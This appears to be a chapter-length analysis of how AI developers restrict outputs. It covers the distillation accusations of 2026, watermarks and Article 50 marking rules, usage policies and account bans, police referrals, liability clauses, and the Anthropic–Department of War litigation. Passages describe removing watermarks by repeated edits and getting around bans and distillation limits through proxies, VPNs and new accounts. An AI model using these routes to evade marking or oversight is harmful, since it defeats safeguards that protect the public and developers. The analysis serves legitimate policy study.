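Developers have most reason to want control over outputs when a competitor uses them for distillation. The competitor sends a stronger model many varied requests and trains its own model on the answers so that it gives similar ones. Any single answer may be ordinary. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained one of Meta's Llama models on answers from an OpenAI model, producing a small model named Alpaca whose outputs resembled ChatGPT's.

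In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and the White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory about distillation. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies had allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used proxy services known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3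 model.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They object to its scale and to how the companies gained access, which they say broke the American developers' terms of use. Some details of their account are puzzling. They date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but list among its sources Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. They also allege that Moonshot used GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download under a permissive licence. These oddities don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason to treat the particulars with caution.

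China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson said that the accusations had no legal basis, that companies everywhere use distillation, and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also rejected the accusations (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

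In the Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the spokesperson accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements, and suggested that the US agencies were giving these terms official support. This resembles Henderson and Lemley's criticism of bans on competition, but it concerns a different kind of term. They think a developer is generally free to refuse someone access altogether, but they doubt that it can grant access and then forbid the customer to compete.

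An American developer that wanted to sue would have several possible claims, none of them easy:

- **Copyright** is of little use, because the developer probably owns no rights in the outputs.
- **Breach of contract** is available against whoever accepted the terms. If a proxy service opened the account, the company that ended up with the data may not have agreed to anything. Preemption is a further obstacle, and the developer would also have to put a figure on its loss.
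- **Trade secret law** has become a popular weapon against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. But it permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, and distillation may qualify.
- **Anti-hacking law** looks more promising here than against ordinary customers. A company that a developer has blocked, and that returns through a disguised account, lacks the permission that the officer in *Van Buren* had.
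- **Trespass** to the developer's computers generally requires harm to the machines. X was allowed to pursue a revised claim against Bright Data after it alleged that data collection had caused server failures.

A US regulator might have an easier case to make than a private developer. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said in early 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in breach of OpenAI's policies. The Commission enforces a federal statute, so the rule against state-made copyrights would not block its case. It would still have to show that breaking a doubtful contract term counts as unfair competition.

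NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate steps to developers: look for suspicious accounts and traffic, share findings with each other and with cloud companies, and "subtly alter" the answers given to suspected distillers so that the collected data is worth less. None of these steps involves going to court. Altering answers comes closest to a restriction that travels with an output, because the flaw stays in the data whoever ends up with it. It also puts honest customers at risk, since a researcher who sends thousands of varied requests may look like a distiller and get subtly worse answers, which are harder to notice than a wrongful refusal.

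### Marks that show where an output came from

Lawmakers have also tried requiring a mark on the output. One of the two main kinds is signed origin data, a record attached to a file that shows which system made it and when. The developer signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can use a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file since. However, the record is easy to lose. A screenshot of a signed image doesn't include it, and many websites strip it from uploaded files.

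A watermark is part of the content itself. In a design for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a new division at each step, and the model slightly favours green. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. If a text has *T* words, *g* of them green, and half the vocabulary is green at each step, the test score is

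*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4).

In a 200-word text without a watermark, about 100 words would be green by chance. If the detector finds 150, *z* is about 7, which would practically never happen by accident. Changing an account number affects only a few words, so the score stays almost as high. If a thorough rewrite brings the count down to 110, *z* falls to 1.4. About one unmarked text in eleven would score at least that high, so the detector can no longer identify the watermark with any confidence.

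Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the evidence adds up. Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that after people had heavily paraphrased marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to identify it, when set to wrongly flag only one unmarked text in 100,000. So a watermark may survive in a rewritten report but probably not in a short email. Henderson and Lemley cite *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024), in which Hanlin Zhang and colleagues prove that no watermark can withstand an attacker who can make small random changes and check that the quality stays the same. The attacker repeats this until the mark is gone, without needing the key.

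Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, where technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing extra time for marking by systems already on the market.

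California's AI Transparency Act requires providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that those systems generate. The disclosure must identify the provider and the system, and the provider must offer a free tool for detecting it. The Act does not cover text. An amendment moved its effective date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

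California also tries to keep the marking intact when a provider licenses its system to another company. The contract must require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure, and a provider that learns of a breach must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley expect little from this because they doubt that such licences are enforceable. But the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system once the provider revokes the licence. That duty is statutory, which is the kind of rule they prefer, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone owns a copyright.

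Neither law forbids anyone from using a marked output. The shelter's fundraising email would not need a mark in California because it is text. In the EU, both the email and the volunteer's honest version might carry a watermark, so the mark would not distinguish them.

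## Usage policies and how developers enforce them

Customers agree to a usage policy when they accept a developer's terms. Anyone who uses the Claude app, for instance, accepts Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which includes the company's usage policy. Unlike a model behaviour policy, a usage policy governs the user rather than the model.

Developers often coordinate their usage policies with how they train their models. Klyman quotes OpenAI's explanation that it removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data because its usage policy forbade such content. But a user can break the policy even when the model does nothing its developer trained it to avoid, for example by asking for an honest-looking charity appeal and sending it out with their own account number. A model may also refuse a request that the policy allows. According to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, triggering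 one of the company's filters does not by itself mean that a customer has broken a rule.

A usage policy can therefore forbid what a filter can't recognise, but the developer still has to find out that someone broke it.

### From approving applications to listing prohibitions

OpenAI used to know much more about downstream use because it decided in advance which applications to allow. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company made clear that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor traffic for violations instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and OpenAI could not have reviewed each user's plans.

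Long lists of prohibitions were common by April 2024, when Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, the most of any developer, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. All 30 developers banned illegal content but agreed on much less beyond that. Misinformation appeared in 26 policies, weapons in 7 and the promotion of eating disorders in 4.

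Only 21 policies explicitly mentioned harm to children or child sexual abuse material. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of harm. The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because a ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material but not most misinformation.

### What the policies say now

Anthropic and OpenAI both revised their policies in November 2026. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's on 20 November. They differ on several points that matter to customers:

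| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbids designing, producing or operating them | Forbids developing, procuring or using them |
| Politics | Forbids deception, false information and voter suppression | Also forbids political campaigning and lobbying |
| Police work | Forbids making or suggesting decisions, such as whom to investigate | Requires OpenAI's review and approval |
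| Sexual content | Forbids explicit content in general | Forbids sexual violence, non-consensual content and anything involving minors |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Require review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved | Require human review |
| Training on outputs | Forbids it for any AI model without permission | Forbids it for models meant to replace OpenAI's |
| Testing the safeguards | Forbids attempts to bypass them without permission | Forbids unsolicited safety testing |

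Google's policy is much shorter. The December 2024 version forbade tracking people without their consent and making automated decisions, without human supervision, that harm people's rights in areas such as employment and housing. Google also reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Such exceptions can accommodate honest novelists and historians, but they make it harder for customers to predict how Google will apply the policy.

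Some of the gaps Klyman found have closed. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI explicitly mentioned eating disorders in 2024, and now both do. Their rules on political content now differ. Klyman listed both among nine companies that restricted political content such as campaigning, but Anthropic's current election rules are about deception and disruption. A campaign manager may use Claude, but not ChatGPT, for help with a truthful leaflet.

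OpenAI also again requires advance approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that give other people direct access to its models. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents its new wording on training other models as a clarification of existing limits, but the wording is broad. It covers labelling or selecting training data for a substitute model, even if someone else trains it.

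### Conditions on high-risk uses

A model may be useful in medicine or insurance as long as somebody checks its work, so Anthropic sets conditions on such uses instead of banning them. The conditions cover eleven areas, including medical care, credit, housing, employment and immigration. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The person affected must also be told that AI produced the advice or contributed to the decision.

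The conditions depend on how the output affects someone. They apply to recommending a dose to a particular patient, but not to explaining how a treatment works. Where the law permits, an insurer may let Claude approve and pay a claim in full without human review, but a human must review any refusal or partial payment. The review therefore covers decisions where a mistake would hurt the individual, but does little to prevent wrongly paid claims.

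Anthropic now applies similar conditions when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and it must go into a safe state if the connection fails. A controller that works independently of the model must set the limits on speed, force or dose. These rules resemble the traditional safety engineering that McDermid and colleagues describe, and they address unfit use as much as misuse.

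OpenAI sets less detailed conditions. It forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and from building tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Neither company can easily tell whether the review is real, because an output looks the same whether a doctor studies it for ten minutes or approves it after two seconds.

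### What deployers must pass on

Anthropic applies its policy to the end users of products built on Claude as well as to the companies that build them. Whether end users are contractually bound depends on the terms the deployer had them accept, so in practice Anthropic relies on deployers to pass the rules down. Deployers must also ensure that any chatbot or agent that talks to consumers discloses that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Deployers whose products serve minors must follow further guidelines, and those that build agents are responsible for what the agents do through browsers and other tools.

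A company that resells models from several developers has to reconcile their usage policies. Klyman measured how often pairs of developers agreed on whether to include each of 127 restrictions. Anthropic agreed less than 60% of the time with each of the other developers he listed as having models on Amazon's cloud. A reseller could build separate enforcement for each model or apply the strictest rule to all of them, but in 2024 Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built separate enforcement.

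### From a flag to a ban

Enforcement usually starts with automated systems that scan requests and outputs. User reports supplement these systems, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains. Some of the best leads come from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating it after a tip from WhatsApp. Another OpenAI report, *Cyber Operation* (2025), describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Such outside evidence adds context missing from a request by showing what people did with the outputs.

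Human reviewers then examine some of the flagged accounts. They can't examine all of them closely, at least at Anthropic, which banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

The developer then chooses a penalty. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that warnings to companies using its API depend on thresholds for violations across the whole account. This protects a large deployer from losing service because of one bad customer, but it presumably means that one fraudster among thousands of honest end users may not trigger a warning. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold without affecting its members' other accounts.

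Banned users can appeal and can still log in to export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

### When a developer tells the police

Deciding whether to refer a user to the police is the most difficult step, as a case in Canada showed. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to inform the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not inform the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. The following February the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported eight people dead and about 25 injured, not counting the attacker.

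O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these decisions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that the company had since relaxed its criteria for referring accounts, because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised the Canadian police a direct contact.

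Lowering the threshold will catch more dangerous people, but it will also lead to more reports of harmless ones. Because violent plans are so rare, false alarms are as hard to avoid here as with filters, and a mistaken police visit does more harm than a mistaken refusal. The letter includes no estimate of how many more referrals the new criteria would produce.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. A Korean lawyer's column about the litigation, 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out an awkward incentive, since a company that looks for dangerous conversations may end up with more responsibility than one that never looks. The column recommends that companies settle in advance who decides on a referral and by what criteria, and keep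 a record that nobody can alter later.

Police can also ask a developer for information. OpenAI (2026) hands over user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, which is few for a service with over a billion users.

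### What the published figures count

Anthropic's bans fell from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then rose steeply. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July edition (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many.

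Anthropic gained many users in this period and may have become better at detecting violations, so the eightfold rise in banned accounts doesn't show that misuse rose eightfold. Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for other breaches of its terms, and the total doesn't separate them from fraudsters and hackers. One operator can open thousands of accounts, so the total doesn't measure how many people were banned.

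Even a complete breakdown would omit the violations that nobody detected. The figure of 11.4 million could come from a developer that catches nearly every violator or from one that catches a tenth of them. To estimate the share it misses, a developer could have people commit realistic violations on purpose and count how many its systems find, or have reviewers examine a random sample of ordinary traffic. The reviewers would still miss an honest-looking email that someone later used for fraud.

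Appeals give some idea of how many bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In the second half of 2024 the share was about 4%. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that its reviewers became more lenient. Most banned users never appeal, and the figures don't show how many of them had done nothing wrong.

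Reports of child sexual abuse material are easier to interpret, but they measure something different from harmful outputs. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of these, it had matched a file to a database of known abuse material. These matches mostly concern what users uploaded, not what Claude produced. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the same period. The gap may reflect differences in user numbers, products or detection methods, so it can't show which company has the bigger problem.

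Threat reports give fewer numbers and more detail. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024, and OpenAI has continued to publish cases through 2026. The reports are useful evidence of how real offenders work, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and can choose only from those it found.

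### The hacking campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The best-known case of enforcement against a state-backed group comes from Anthropic. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity on Claude accounts. Over the next ten days it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the case on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

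Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the operators were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Monitoring detected the group only after some of the damage had occurred, and closing the accounts could not recover any information already taken.

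Almost everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. It did not name the victims, and its report did not include the technical traces that would have let other companies search their own systems for the same intruders. Still, the case is good evidence that a developer that can see its traffic may be able to detect an operation spread over several accounts, connect those accounts and warn the targets. This would have been impossible if the group had run a model on its own computers.

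### How people get around a ban

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. After police released the name of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning banned users had missed. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning under another account, but a person willing to ignore the original rules will probably ignore this one too.

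Regional blocks have the same weakness. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, yet in October 2026 it banned a group of accounts there whose operators had connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that a group banned in August had also connected from Russia through VPNs. Stricter identity checks would make it harder for banned users to return, but they would also burden users who have never broken a rule.

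A banned user can also switch to another company's model, and some operators use several from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's models. The 2025 report of the same title describes a probably Russian operation that came back after OpenAI disrupted it and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos. Sharing information helps if the other company wants to act on it and can identify the same person under a different name and email address.

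Much of the harmful activity never passes through the model. In October, OpenAI banned Russian accounts belonging to an operation it named "Dark Clark", which ran a supposed research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Closing the accounts took away a tool for writing reports, but the centre, its staff and its contacts were outside OpenAI's control.

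A developer can't enforce a policy against a customer whose traffic it can't read, as with the US Department of War's copies of Claude. Anthropic describes automated screening for child abuse material only on its own services. Elsewhere, Anthropic depends on resellers and deployers to detect violations and to be willing to lose the customer's business.

### The case for having a policy anyway

These failures all involve people determined to break the rules. But Klyman argues that a policy can encourage responsible use even without enforcement, because most people have no interest in generating prohibited content. Companies have another reason to comply, since their lawyers want to avoid a breach of contract. A bank that reads Anthropic's rules on credit decisions will probably add a human reviewer, even though nobody at Anthropic is watching. Klyman is more doubtful that policies fundamentally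 change what the average individual does, and he doesn't measure the effect on companies or individuals.

A usage policy also gives a developer grounds for closing a customer's account. Closing a paying customer's account without a stated reason might expose the developer to a claim for breach of contract. With a policy in place, it can act without proving a crime or waiting for the police to decide whether there was one. Rules that reach beyond proven crimes also make it easier to ban honest people, so a working appeals process matters.

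When a developer publishes its rules, other people can cite them. The three US security agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026 cited breaches of American developers' terms of use. Reporters and researchers can compare what a company forbids with what its models do. Klyman notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but doesn't require them to enforce those policies. Chinese rules require providers to act against users who break the law.

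Enforcement has also uncovered operations that extended far beyond a chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led the company to a fake think tank in Israel with copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI could close only the ChatGPT accounts, but publishing its findings gave the academics, journalists and social media companies involved a chance to respond.

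Strict enforcement can harm honest users. Klyman writes that a ban on drug-related content can obstruct charities that try to make drug use less dangerous, and that researchers may avoid testing a model's safety if they could lose their accounts. He cites a study that found none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. For such testing at Anthropic and OpenAI, outside researchers still need permission from the company whose product they want to criticise.

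Developers set the rules themselves. Individual customers can't negotiate them, but large ones sometimes can. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may grant case-by-case exceptions to selected partners. The published policies therefore don't reliably show what the most powerful customers have agreed to.

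### How the same terms move risk to customers

The terms that restrict what customers may do also limit what they can claim if the model fails. Newman and Sawicki found that the terms for 84 of the 86 tools they studied excluded or limited warranties, the promises that a product will work as expected. Seventy-three had terms meant to prevent negligence claims. Claude's terms put use of the service "solely at your own risk", and ChatGPT's exclude liability for indirect losses such as lost profits.

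The terms of 72 tools also capped the damages a customer could recover, most often at a fixed sum or some measure of the fees paid. Adobe's terms for its image generator Firefly, for example, limit damages to $100 or the last three months' fees, whichever is greater. Under those terms, a company that had paid $60 over the last three months and lost $40,000 because of a faulty output could recover at most $100 if the cap held.

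A liability cap limits only the claims of the customer who agreed to it. A pensioner who loses money to a scam never accepted the developer's terms and can still sue. Developers deal with that risk through indemnities, in which the customer promises to cover the developer's losses if someone else brings a claim. Newman and Sawicki found indemnities in the terms of 75 tools. In 60 of these, using the service could trigger the promise even if the customer had broken no rule.

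Together, these clauses can leave a deployer paying for both its own losses and the developer's. If a letting agency uses a model to screen tenants and wrongly rejects one, the tenant may sue the agency. The agency can recover little from the developer because of the cap, and if the tenant also sues the developer, the agency may have to pay for that too. Anthropic's condition that a qualified person review such decisions protects tenants, but it also makes it easier to blame the agency, because that person remains responsible for the accuracy of what the agency decides.

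There are good reasons to put some of the risk on deployers. The agency knows how it uses the model and can check the result, while the developer may not know the agency exists. But the developer knows far more about how often the model fails, and only the developer can retrain it. Klyman objects that usage policies often give users duties they are badly placed to fulfil. His example is a person at risk of self-harm who turns to a chatbot for help. It makes little sense to hold that person responsible for the chatbot's answer.

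Business customers get better terms on intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) commit the company to protect customers of its programming interface against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as when the customer should have known about the infringement. Of the 86 sets of terms that Newman and Sawicki examined, only two offered users comparable protection against copyright claims. OpenAI's promise wouldn't help the letting agency, since the tenant's complaint isn't about intellectual property.

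It is uncertain how much of this courts would enforce. Newman and Sawicki report that US courts generally enforce exclusions of warranties and caps on damages, but that the law on excluding whole categories of damages is less settled, especially in consumer terms. The terms for some tools disclaim all liability, and Newman and Sawicki consider the effect of that unclear. Even an unenforceable term can discourage a customer from suing, so they recommend that lawmakers void the most one-sided clauses and consider penalising companies that use too many of them.

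An indemnity is also worth only what the developer can collect from the customer. A bank can reimburse a developer for a lost lawsuit, but a fraudster using a false name and a stolen card almost certainly won't. The contracts therefore shift risk most reliably to the solvent, identifiable businesses that are least likely to misuse the model on purpose.

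## When a government customer demands every lawful use

Most customers accept a developer's usage policy or buy from someone else. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) instead insisted on a lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the customer use a model for anything the law permits. The clause removes only the contractual rules that are stricter than the law, so the model's trained refusals stay in place.

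### From a negotiation to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had already loosened its usual rules for them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the usage policy for the department's work allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the weapon by itself.

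At first the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services. From then on, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted a general policy.

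Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and let the department exclude it from contracts. He also warned that he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

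Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Anthropic that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

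### A promise that Anthropic could not check

In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic could neither control nor monitor a deployed model, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy a purely contractual limit. The government later dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but the department tests each new version and decides when to install it.

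The same finding shows how little the two restrictions could do by themselves. Suppose the department had accepted them and then used Claude to search millions of Americans' records. Anthropic would have received no prompt, log or warning. It could have learned of the breach only from someone such as an official, a reporter or an employee of the contractor whose platform the department used. It could then have sued or withheld its next model, but the surveillance would already have taken place.

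At least once, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record doesn't show what the executive was worried about. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. Michael's memo still listed the episode as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Asking contractors was probably one of the few ways Anthropic could find out whether the department was keeping its promise.

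Anthropic could not enforce the term technically, but the department still had reason to fight so hard over it, because a customer that intends to comply with its contracts has to work out what they mean. The department's lawyers would have had to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance and how much human involvement makes a weapon no longer autonomous, and commanders would have had to follow their answers.

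### Anthropic's win in California

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's announcement accusing Anthropic of "arrogance" and Michael's memo complaining about the company's conduct in the press. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

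The statute behind this designation, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hidden malicious code, and found that openly insisting on a contract term was not such an act. The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record discussed any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time, when it should have come from the department's intelligence under secretary.

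The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin rejected only Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The judgment does not require the department to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and MeriTalk reported that the department was already well into its move away from Claude. Michael had said in June that the transition was about two-thirds complete.

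### Anthropic's loss in Washington

Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic lost there by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
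|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
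| Was the notice adequate? | No, it should have come first | Yes, it came promptly and Anthropic could then respond |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, describes how the majority read the 2018 Act. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so the judges focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

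Both courts considered the same dispute but drew opposite conclusions about why the government acted, so the wording doesn't explain their disagreement about free speech. The majority was also more willing to defer to the department on national security.

The majority relied heavily on Claude's training. Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. These are real concerns for a military customer, but they are mostly about trained refusals, which a lawful-use clause would not remove. One refusal the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the government version. Anthropic worked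 with the agency to fix the problem.

At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic itself cites unpredictability as one reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is also a weak reason for excluding Anthropic in particular, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

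Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 Act against "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a certain threat as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. Her objection has some force. The words "any person" help the majority on who can pose a risk, but they don't settle what that person must be likely to do, and "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. If the relevant restriction is the usage policy, it is also doubtful that Anthropic was "able" to enforce it by technical means. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to other threats.

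Anthropic's victory in August had limited practical effect because the two designations are separate. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) pointed out that the ruling left the second designation in place. Michael confirmed after the ruling that the department still considered the company a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

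Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides then asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

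Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two restrictions are wise, and their reasoning would apply either way. Lin's reasoning would bar the government from punishing a company for defending its restrictions in public, while the D.C. Circuit's would let the department exclude a company that has them.

### What other developers accepted

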